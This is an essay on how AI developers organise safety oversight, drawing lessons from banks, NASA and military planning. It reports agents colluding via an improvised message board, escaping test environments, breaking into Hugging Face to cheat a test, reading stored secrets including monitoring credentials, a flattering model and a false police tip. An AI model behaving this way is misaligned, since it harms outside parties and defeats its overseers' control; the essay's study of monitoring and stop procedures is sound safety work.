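Altman says that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). A company's use of scarce resources is a better guide to its priorities than its executives' statements. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, but Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, reports that the team got only about 1% to 2%. Even a safety team with an excellent reporting line can find few problems if someone else controls the computers it needs for its tests.

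But commercial pressure doesn't always override safety concerns. Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of a model called Astra in autumn 2026 after it failed the company's own safety tests, though one cancelled launch can't show how often this happens.

### Duties, careers and dismissal

An AI engineer who objects to a launch can resign and may soon be working for a competitor, while a soldier who refuses a lawful order or deserts during a campaign can go to prison. Most American companies can also dismiss an employee at any time without giving a reason, whereas the U.S. Army usually has to follow a formal procedure before it ends an officer's career. Army officers depend less on a single boss for promotion than company employees do, because central boards decide whom to promote, though the boards rely heavily on reports from the officers' superiors.

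Safety staff have some power because they can easily leave, and a company that ignores them may lose people it can't easily replace. But every resignation removes someone who might have objected to the next launch, and the people who stay may be those who worry least. High turnover also makes mission command harder, because it relies on people who know each other well. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years. An army officer with the same length of service would be very junior, but Robinson was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

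Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind complained in a 2024 open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on people at the company who tried to publish research on AI risks. He also thought OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish.

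Former employees' motives can also be hard to judge. After Robinson resigned, some people online demanded that anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. This seems fair, though shares don't affect everyone's motives in the same way. Someone who still holds shares may lose money by criticising the company, but no longer runs that risk after selling them.

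OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn. Its spokesperson said they had broken company policies on access to sensitive information, and that an investigation had confirmed they handled such information outside the company's procedures. The statement appears in 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article on the departures.

In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues give a different explanation for each case. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, while OpenAI was still working out its rules for such a case. Mikita Balesni was seeking agreement among companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says board members and senior executives knew about this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Jasmine Wang had permission to read an executive's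 email for recruiting. She says she later asked IT staff to remove her access, that they did not, and that she reported herself within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. All three deny leaking to the press.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly right, since people can break a rule in good faith. Joshua Achiam, who was OpenAI's chief futurist until July, argued that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that the kind of information they allegedly mishandled matters a great deal. That seems correct, because sharing a model's weights would justify dismissal almost anywhere, while telling an invited investigator slightly more than a half-written policy allowed would not.

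Armies also punish leaks, in some cases with years in prison. But soldiers usually know which documents are secret, and they get a formal chance to answer the charge. A company could easily adopt both practices. It could also require a board committee to approve the dismissal of anyone on the safety staff, so that no single executive could remove a critic.

### What happened when banks appointed risk officers

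Banks have a conflict much like the one between deployment teams and safety staff. Traders can earn bonuses by taking risks, and a chief risk officer is supposed to restrain them. Because the 2008 crisis hit many banks at once, researchers could check which oversight arrangements were associated with smaller losses.

Aebi and colleagues collected data on 372 American banks in 2006 and followed them from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank's shares lost 38% of their value. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and profits than the others, while those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Most of the other features they studied made no significant difference.

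This is the most direct evidence on reporting lines, but it comes from only 54 to 85 banks, mostly larger ones, so a few unusual banks could have had a big effect on the result. Aebi and colleagues also measured how shareholders fared, not how much harm the banks did to anyone else. They note that a powerful risk officer may reduce a bank's returns during a boom, when its competitors are taking more risk. A chief executive who restrains an AI company while its rivals race ahead would have the same difficulty with investors.

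Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, looked at the risk officer's power instead. They scored 74 large American bank groups on whether the group had a chief risk officer, how well it paid that officer compared with other executives, how often the board's risk committee met and whether the committee's members had worked in banking. When a bank's score rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), its tail risk, meaning how far its shares fell on the stock market's worst days, was 0.62 standard deviations lower the following year. Its overall volatility was 0.6 standard deviations lower.

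These are large effects, but a bank's caution might explain both its score and its risk. A cautious bank may pay its risk officer well and also make safer loans. If so, a reckless bank wouldn't become safe by raising the officer's salary. Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by comparing each bank with itself over time and by allowing for its past risks, but they couldn't fully rule out a change in culture that affected both the score and the risk. In a later version covering 1995 to 2010, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) again found lower tail risk at banks with higher scores, along with higher returns on assets.

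Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin (2017) found in *The Hazards of Expert Control* that banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the new, complex derivatives that these officers might have been expected to discourage.

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin suggest two reasons. The first is that risk officers wanted to maximise returns for a given amount of risk and saw derivatives as a good way to do it. According to a summary from the American Sociological Association, risk officers also came to see a bank's safety margin as a waste of shareholders' money, so they tried to bring risk up to the permitted limit. The second is that trading managers may have watched their own risks less carefully once that was someone else's job.

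The studies conflict on derivatives, because Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with higher scores before the crisis traded fewer of them. This may be partly because Pernell, Jung and Dobbin studied what happened after a bank created the post of chief risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli mostly measured how much power the officer had. A weak risk officer could easily be worse than none if everyone else relaxes. Even a bank with both a chief risk officer and a board risk committee can fail badly, as JPMorgan Chase did when it lost $6 billion on a trading strategy in 2012 (Bank Director, *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?*, 2012).

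For an AI developer, this suggests that what the head of safety is judged on matters as much as whom they report to. Someone who earns a bonus for each "safe launch" will look for ways to call launches safe. A better measure would be how well the company's tests predict real problems. The company should also keep holding product heads responsible for the harm their launches do, so that they don't treat safety as another department's job.

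### Columbia and the submarine Navy

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia about 82 seconds after launch. NASA engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit to see how bad the damage was, but managers didn't pursue the requests. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam. Managers were under pressure to finish a stage of the International Space Station by February 2004. Foam had hit earlier shuttles without destroying one, so managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. They expected engineers to prove the wing was unsafe, when they should have demanded proof that it was safe. NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money and played little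 part in the discussions about the foam.

The board's main remedy for this was an independent technical authority, which would set technical requirements and decide every request to waive one. NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The shuttle's managers would still decide when to fly, but they could no longer waive a requirement because it was delaying a launch.

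One of the board's models was SUBSAFE, a U.S. Navy programme that began after the submarine USS Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board. SUBSAFE deliberately covers only whether the hull will keep water out and whether the crew can recover from flooding. The board praised its clear requirements, its reluctance to grant waivers, its separate inspectors and its habit of teaching people about the Thresher. The Navy has never lost a submarine that SUBSAFE had certified. The USS Scorpion, lost in 1968, had not been certified.

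This record is impressive, though nobody can tell how much of it is due to independence and how much to better designs and training. The Navy also has a great advantage over an AI developer, because it knows how to test whether a weld will survive at a given depth, while no one can yet certify that a very capable model will behave well in every situation.

Hull safety, like air traffic control, is technical work that suits detailed control. A submarine captain has wide freedom in choosing how to hunt an enemy but must follow the rules on hull repairs. An AI company could still set up a similar authority for requirements that can be checked, such as which tests must be complete, who can access the model weights and whether monitoring is on. Only that authority could grant an exception. This arrangement would be easier to defend than a general veto over launches, because a product head who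 met the requirements could go ahead even if the authority disliked the product.

### Robinson's case against trial and error

Robinson wanted AI companies to borrow from industries that already handle dangerous technology. He had helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that "the time for trial and error is over", according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026).

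OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and strengthens the safeguards, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Robinson accepted that the company had done well this way, but objected that the approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that these grow as models become more capable. If, for example, each new generation of models doubled the damage from a failure, then after ten generations each failure would do about 1,000 times as much harm. Even a company that learned something from every failure might not survive the next one.

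The argument depends on whether safeguards improve more slowly than the potential damage grows. Robinson thought they did, because researchers' understanding of how to make models behave as intended was falling behind the models' capabilities. He proposed that developers not build much stronger models until they know how to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching. He also wanted layers of backup, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* quotes him as writing that, as far as he knew, he had never met an OpenAI colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or nuclear reactors from melting down.

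OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. The shelved Astra launch supports this to some extent. But holding back a model that failed a test doesn't show that the tests are good enough, and Robinson's complaint was partly about the quality of the tests.

The comparison with aviation and nuclear power has limits. Both industries also relied on trial and error, and learned many of their rules from accidents. But they now have decades of data on how valves and engines fail, while AI developers have nothing comparable for models that may be only months old. A company that copied a nuclear plant's paperwork without knowing as much about how its own systems fail could become slow without becoming much safer. Still, hiring a few people who have run dangerous systems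 would be cheap, and backups are most useful when nobody knows exactly what will go wrong.

Robinson also said that the problem was OpenAI's culture, not a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). If he is right, redrawing reporting lines would help less than the bank studies suggest, just as paying a risk officer more might not make a reckless bank safe. He concluded that the push for safety would have to come from outside the company.

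One partial answer is to appoint outsiders to the board. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. He had warned that rapidly improving AI could cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future, so he seems unlikely to ignore bad news. But directors are part-time, and even a worried one needs someone inside the company to find out what is happening.

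### Auditors who answer to the board

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that an internal audit team should do this. He bases the argument on the three lines model, which most listed companies use to divide up work on risk. In this model, "line" also covers people whom an army would call staff. The table shows how the model might work at an AI developer.

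| Group | Who belongs to it | What they do about risk |
|---|---|---|
| First line | Researchers, product heads and deployment teams | Manage the risks that their own work creates |
| Second line | Safety staff | Advise the first line, monitor it and challenge it |
| Third line | Internal auditors | Check whether the first two groups' methods work, and tell the board |

Internal auditors don't run the company's safety tests, so they can criticise those tests without criticising their own work.

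Schuett expects three main benefits from internal audit. Auditors could discover that a safety practice doesn't work, for example that a test for biological risks is two years old and every model now passes it. They could also give the board a more accurate picture than executives do, and receive complaints from employees who don't trust their managers. In other industries, researchers have found that internal audit is associated with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These findings are mostly correlations, and well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors.

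One objection is that every audit takes up the time of people who are also trying to test or release a model. Gomez and colleagues find that the burden depends on what the auditors check. Audits of a model's behaviour cause the most delay, because they can hold up a release and quickly go out of date. Audits of security and monitoring cause less. Audits of governance, such as who may approve a launch and whether warnings reach that person, cause the least delay and stay valid the longest.

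At one major release every 110 days, a company that audited its models once a year would release about three between audits. It would make more sense to audit governance yearly and leave most checks of individual models to safety staff and outside evaluators, with an occasional surprise inspection. Friction would then be a fairly weak objection, because the audits that cause the least friction cover the problems that outside testers are least able to see.

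Capture is a more serious worry. Senior managers may gradually gain influence over the auditors, especially if they set the audit budget or can offer the head of audit a better job. To reduce this risk, the board could appoint the head of audit, set the team's pay and budget, and meet the auditors without executives present. That won't help much if the directors are close to the chief executive. Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker's reporting describes OpenAI's board as filled with Altman's allies, though that description may fit less well since Christiano's later appointment.

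Schuett also concedes that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practices. Someone who has spent 20 years auditing invoices may not notice that a model is behaving well only because it has recognised that it is being tested. Gomez and colleagues discuss a mixed arrangement, in which a permanent head of audit inside the company brings in outside specialists. Giving the specialists access only to what they need reduces the risk of leaks, but an executive who decides what they need can also hide things, so the head of audit should make that decision.

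A useful first audit would trace each serious warning from the company's last five launches up the hierarchy. The auditors could compare what the testers wrote, what the head of safety passed on and what the chief executive saw before approving the launch. This would show the board where any warnings had become milder.

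## How quickly AI developers have noticed and stopped failures

In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw an AI agent reach the internet without permission and use a message board that agents had improvised inside the company's systems. When OpenAI handled a related security incident on 5 July, the leaders in charge did not know about the board or what it meant. Six days later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

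That attack is one of three failures with enough published dates to estimate how long a developer took to observe a problem, orient (work out what it meant), decide and act. The other two are a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the police in 2026. All three became public because something went wrong, and most of the dates come from the companies themselves. A developer that catches a problem within minutes may have nothing to announce, so these cases can show where delays occurred but not how fast developers usually respond.

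### The flattering ChatGPT update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users complained over the weekend. Sam Altman acknowledged the problem on Sunday 27 April, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about a day later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

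OpenAI also explained the failure quickly. On 30 April, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, called its first explanation "relatively thin". Two days later OpenAI published the fuller account, which Willison compared to a good report on a computer outage.

OpenAI withdrew the update three days after releasing it, which is fairly fast, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a great many people probably used the flattering version. The more important mistake came before the release. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but its scores were good, the users who tried it early liked it, and OpenAI had no test for flattery. OpenAI launched the update anyway and has not said who made that decision.

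Testers had therefore noticed the problem in time, but only as a vague feeling, and OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers. A flattery test would probably have helped most, because it would have given the testers a number to support their concern. Letting testers delay an update for a few days might also have worked, if someone had used the time to build that test. OpenAI later promised to block launches over such concerns even when the numbers look good.

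### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to a cybersecurity test. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to the test and advise that the test need not stop |
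| 5 July | A shared service has crashed. Responders find that agents had taken control of it, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests with a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether its own data is affected |
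| 19 July | A new alert arrives at 12:03 UTC. Responders start stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI began stopping the tests 54 days after the first sighting and 22 days after the June alert. On 27 June, the on-call staff noticed the activity, correctly traced it to the test, and knew that agents were using a message board, so observation was not the main problem. OpenAI doesn't explain in its account of that day why the staff advised against stopping. A plausible reason is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so an alert about hacking looked normal.

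More local authority would probably not have helped that day, since the people on the spot didn't think a stop was necessary. Collecting reports centrally might have helped, but only if someone had the job of comparing them. Anyone who knew about both the May sighting and the June alert would have seen agents misusing the same kind of service in two different sets of work, which is harder to dismiss as a quirk of one test.

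The restart on 7 July seems the clearest missed chance. OpenAI had already taken the service offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found, but the people in charge hadn't understood that agents in supposedly separate tests were working together. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. A rule that nobody restarts a test until someone has explained every known warning sign might have prevented the attack, though only if the team from May had heard about the review.

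Better observation would have helped most after the restart. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, at least nine days earlier than the alert of 19 July. This is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had tuned the monitors after the incident to recognise this kind of behaviour. An alert also achieves little if people respond as they did on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in.

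On 19 July, responders took five hours and 34 minutes after the alert to make the first stop. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and extended their control over part of OpenAI's research systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents in the earlier tests needed less than four hours to find a way of cheating on the whole test. In Boyd's terms, the agents could complete a loop before the company did. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the response time it took to work out what the alert meant, or how long, if at all, responders waited for approval, so outsiders can't tell whether giving responders more authority to act on their own would have helped.

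Stopping all work with the models took much longer than stopping the tests. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack. It then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. Even a responder with full authority to stop a model needs to know where all its copies are.

Outside investigators checked only part of this story. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They studied how the agents behaved, not how managers responded. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation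 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a wider range of 26 June to 13 July. Neither range includes the May sighting or the hours after the July alert.

OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its key findings and published several facts that make it look bad, which is some reason to trust the timeline. But the facts that matter most for judging its response, such as who approved the restart and what they had been told, are still missing. METR has since called for independent investigations of why agents misbehave, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Those investigators should also ask who knew what and when they knew it.

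### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to make up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The model's instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but "did not rule out form submissions" (Anthropic's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

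Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Two days later it told the public in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which also describes models getting around restrictions on other real websites. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

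Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them, and then found it in their records, marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", though 81 days passed between the tip and the call to the police, which is closer to three months. The article doesn't say when Anthropic noticed the tip. If it noticed in October, nearly all the delay was in observing, but if it noticed in August, the delay was mostly in deciding to tell anyone, which would be much harder to excuse.

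More local authority could hardly have helped, because the task was automated and probably nobody was watching it. A monitor that flagged every form a model sent to a real organisation could have caught the tip the same day. The instructions listed prohibited actions but left one out, which is a familiar weakness of detailed control. Adding the purpose, such as "practise using websites without affecting anyone outside the company", might have covered the gap, though a model may not follow an intent any better than a list.

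An earlier Anthropic case shows more clearly how long observation can take. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic didn't find out until August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company searched about 141,000 test records for such incidents in July but missed a set of tests with internet access. Anthropic found the missed tests while collecting records to share with METR.

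Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed without finding any further incidents as serious as the four Anthropic already knew about. The evidence from January had been in Anthropic's files for about seven months before preparations for an outside evaluator led the company to look at it, so collecting more data wouldn't have helped.

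### Standing authority to stop

In all of these cases, developers seem to have lost days or weeks because they didn't notice a problem or didn't understand it. Waiting for permission can account for a few hours at most, at least on the published evidence. This weakens the usual argument that delegation saves time, since deciding faster helps little when people don't know there is a decision to make.

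But delegation can also let someone act while people are still confused. A person with standing authority to stop can halt a test or withdraw a model without asking anyone first. On U.S. Army firing ranges, anyone of any rank who sees something dangerous can call a cease-fire, without having to prove that someone is about to be shot. Those in charge of the range then decide when firing resumes.

Since the attack, OpenAI has taken a step in this direction with its rule of pausing after 30 minutes of doubt. The people who respond to the most serious alerts can also end the experiment. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying behaviour, so a pause should come within about an hour, compared with more than five and a half hours on 19 July.

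The 30-minute rule might also have changed what happened on 27 June. The on-call staff knew that the activity was real, so they couldn't have dismissed the alert as a false positive. Under the rule, they would have had to pause the test if OpenAI had classed the alert as serious enough.

Such a rule will cause many unnecessary pauses, and a company should want it to. A responder should stop a test if:

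**probability that the problem is real > cost of a pause ÷ harm that the pause would prevent**

Suppose pausing a test costs $20,000 and letting a real break-in continue for another day does $2 million of damage. The responder should pause the test if the chance of a real break-in is above 1%. If the chance is 5%, the responder will be wrong 19 times out of 20, but those 20 pauses cost $400,000 and prevent $2 million of damage.

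If a manager demands an apology for every false alarm, responders will soon start waiting until they are sure, and in the Hugging Face case that took until 20 July. It would be better to thank the responder, record what set off the alarm and improve the monitor if the false alarms continue. Too many false alarms are still a problem, because tired staff begin to ignore them. A company could reasonably take someone off the duty list for repeatedly stopping work without good reason, but not for a single mistake made in good faith.

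Far more people can safely have the authority to stop work than to start it. Suppose 30 people can each pause tests, and each pauses one by mistake once a year. At $20,000 a pause, their mistakes cost $600,000 a year. If the same 30 people could each release a model alone and made mistakes just as often, the company would have 30 bad releases a year, and even one might do lasting harm. Stopping also takes less knowledge than starting. Not understanding what an agent is doing is a good reason to pause a test, but nobody should restart the test until they do understand.

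Whoever approves a restart should therefore know more than the person who ordered the stop, and shouldn't be someone who is waiting for the test's results. OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run, who can approve restarting it, and which teams must respond. The rule about restarting is probably the more valuable one, given what happened after 7 July.

Stopping a model that customers already use requires more care, because some of them may depend on it. The person on duty could have the authority to restore the previous version, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, but need a second person's agreement to switch off the service entirely. Neither power extends to a halt lasting months, which requires a plan.

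Software can stop some actions faster than any person on call. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. A false alarm interrupts only one task, so the decision is easy to automate. OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown for severe problems.

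The switch also has to be out of the agents' reach. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. A developer should regularly test whether its stop procedure would work against a model that had already taken over the system running it, and whether the person on duty overnight would be willing to use the procedure.

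## Planning staff and plans to pause

A person on duty can stop a test in minutes, but keeping a company's largest training run stopped for weeks takes a plan. Hundreds of people need other work, competitors keep going, and somebody has to decide what would make it safe to restart the run. Armies give problems like this to staff officers who spend nearly all their time planning.

### Three planning horizons

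A large U.S. Army headquarters divides planning among cells by how far ahead each one plans. The current operations cell runs today's fighting and plans hours or days ahead. The future operations cell adjusts the operation over the following days or weeks, for example by moving a reserve closer to where the commander may need it. The plans cell works on what comes after the present order, often weeks or months away. Battalions have too few officers to separate these jobs.

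The planners work apart from daily operations because urgent tasks would otherwise displace long-term planning. An officer answering radio calls about a convoy under fire should attend to the convoy, so someone else needs to plan for next month.

The Lightning Press' *Marine Corps Planning Process (MCPP)* summarises how U.S. Marine staffs turn a problem into a plan. They first define the problem, which the Marines consider the most important step. They then develop several options, test them in a wargame and compare them for the commander, who picks one or combines them. Finally, they write the orders and hand the plan to the people who will carry it out, using briefings, drills and rehearsals. A shortened version lets a Marine expeditionary unit start some tasks within six hours, but it depends heavily on the unit's existing standard procedures.

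Separate planners can lose touch with events. For example, they might spend three weeks preparing to attack a town that the enemy left on the second day. In the Army, the future operations cell is supposed to prevent this by linking the plans and current operations cells. Marine commanders can also appoint a "proponent", someone who helped write the plan and then joins the staff supervising it, to answer questions and help adjust it. The Marines also treat a plan as a hypothesis to test and refine as they carry it out. The proponent is probably the easiest of these ideas for an AI company to copy. Whoever writes the plan for responding to a dangerous test result could join the on-call staff for the first weeks after the plan takes effect.

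### Branches, decision points and critics

A branch is an alternative that planners prepare in case events upset the main plan. A decision point is the time or place at which the commander has to choose between the main plan and a branch.

Suppose a battalion plans to cross a river by a bridge at 06:00. The enemy may destroy the bridge, so the planners prepare a branch that uses a ford two miles south. Engineers need three hours to get the ford ready, so the commander has to choose by 03:00. The planners also send scouts to watch the bridge, because the commander can't choose well without knowing whether it is still standing. In general:

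**Latest time to decide = time the branch must be ready − time needed to prepare it**

During the wargame, one officer plays the enemy and tries to beat the plan, perhaps by blowing up the bridge at 05:00, when it is too late to prepare the ford. The red team officer questions the planners' assumptions, and might ask why everyone believes the ford is shallow in spring. Assigning someone to criticise the plan makes criticism a duty instead of an act of disloyalty. But people can easily ignore a critic they expect to object to everything, so it helps to make the planners answer each objection in writing.

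An AI company needs people to criticize its plans as well as its models. A critic might have asked OpenAI what would happen if an automatic shutdown failed. One of OpenAI's did fail in September 2026, and the training run continued for another two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

### A safety threshold as a decision point

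A safety framework is in effect a set of contingency plans. The main plan is to train and release a model. A capability threshold is a decision point, and the safeguards the company requires beyond it are a branch. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it.

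OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company applied the Critical threshold for cybersecurity to its Astra model. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Over a few days, tests showed large advances in coding and hacking. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from the tests and experts' assessments that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused all internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent.

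OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model met the threshold, the first to do so. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. The Astra launch that OpenAI shelved that autumn was presumably of a later version.

Acting on "cannot rule out" was a good decision, because waiting for confirmation would have left Astra under weaker controls for another 26 days. But it was a judgment, and the framework requires several more, including how many systems count as "many" and when safeguards have reduced a risk "sufficiently".

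OpenAI didn't have a branch plan ready when it needed one. On 18 August, it still hadn't restarted a significant number of Astra jobs because it was moving them to environments that were secure enough. The company had done better with biology in June 2025, when it set out its preparations while its models were still approaching the High threshold.

A bigger problem is that the decision point came too late for the worst known incident, the attack on Hugging Face. Astra took no part in the attack, and no earlier model had received the Critical rating, so the framework's extra requirements for developing Critical models did not yet apply to the models that carried it out. OpenAI concedes in its technical report on the attack that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents when it published the report.

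Capability thresholds also measure what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI has described an internal model that often kept looking for ways to act outside its test environment, where earlier models would have stopped and gone back to the user. A framework needs a decision point for such behaviour too, even if the model's hacking scores are unremarkable.

### Who plans beyond the next launch

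Someone has to write these branches and keep them up to date, preferably someone with no launch duties. It isn't clear who does this at AI developers. Neither of OpenAI's August announcements mentions a team that plans for future models and is free of launch work. The Safety Advisory Group looks after the framework, but its members are leaders from across the company, who presumably also run departments.

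OpenAI's Preparedness team may have been the nearest thing to a plans cell. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the team owned the framework OpenAI is now revising, and that the company has since divided the team's work by subject.

The former OpenAI safety employee David Robinson thinks the company rushes from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care, according to The News International. If the only people thinking about next year's models also write the launch reports, they will usually put the reports first because those have a deadline. Two or three planners with no launch duties might be enough. They would need to see test results every week, since a plan based on January's models could be useless by June.

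### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold, with no start date, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI spent the time securing its research systems and extending its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

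Sam Altman said that no single event had caused the slowdown, according to 华尔街见闻. It followed a series of findings that models were improving faster than expected and were misaligned to varying degrees. Some of the new protections went beyond the framework, so OpenAI was improvising part of its plan.

The second pause followed an escape on 20 September. A research model in a closed training environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools. TechSpot reports that work would resume once OpenAI had checked its fixes and finished more adversarial testing. The company planned a new training run instead of continuing with the model that had escaped.

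Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, after an 11-day pause. OpenAI announced it about three weeks later, on 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company is now training its most advanced models without internet access until it considers its safeguards good enough. 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026) adds that OpenAI had kept a few connections to services for purposes such as logging, and that its own testing agents found flaws in nearly all of these services.

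These pauses show that a leading developer can stop some of its most valuable work for a week or two and survive. But the September escape came 33 days after OpenAI described its new safeguards, which suggests that its conditions for restarting allowed some work to resume before it understood all the escape routes.

### Why stopping is hard to improvise

Armies plan for operational pauses, which U.S. doctrine defines as temporary halts that let a force rebuild its strength before it outruns its supplies. An AI company whose models improve faster than its safeguards is in a somewhat similar position, except that it can keep going after its safeguards fall behind, while a tank has to stop when it runs out of fuel.

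A company that hasn't prepared to stop will find it hard even if its leaders want to. It is difficult to notice that it is time to stop when the signs are subtle and stopping would ruin a year's work. Once the project stops, managers have to find work for everyone while also trying to understand the danger. If they let people choose their own work, some researchers may carry on making models more capable. Staff who don't know the plan may worry about losing their jobs and press for a restart, and those who disagree with the pause can take their knowledge to a rival. Managers who foresee these problems have an incentive to delay the pause.

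Preparation makes most of this easier. The company can decide in advance which safety projects researchers would join, promise that nobody will lose pay, and explain to new employees that long pauses are part of the job. That explanation probably matters most, because researchers who think the danger is imaginary will look for ways around any pause.

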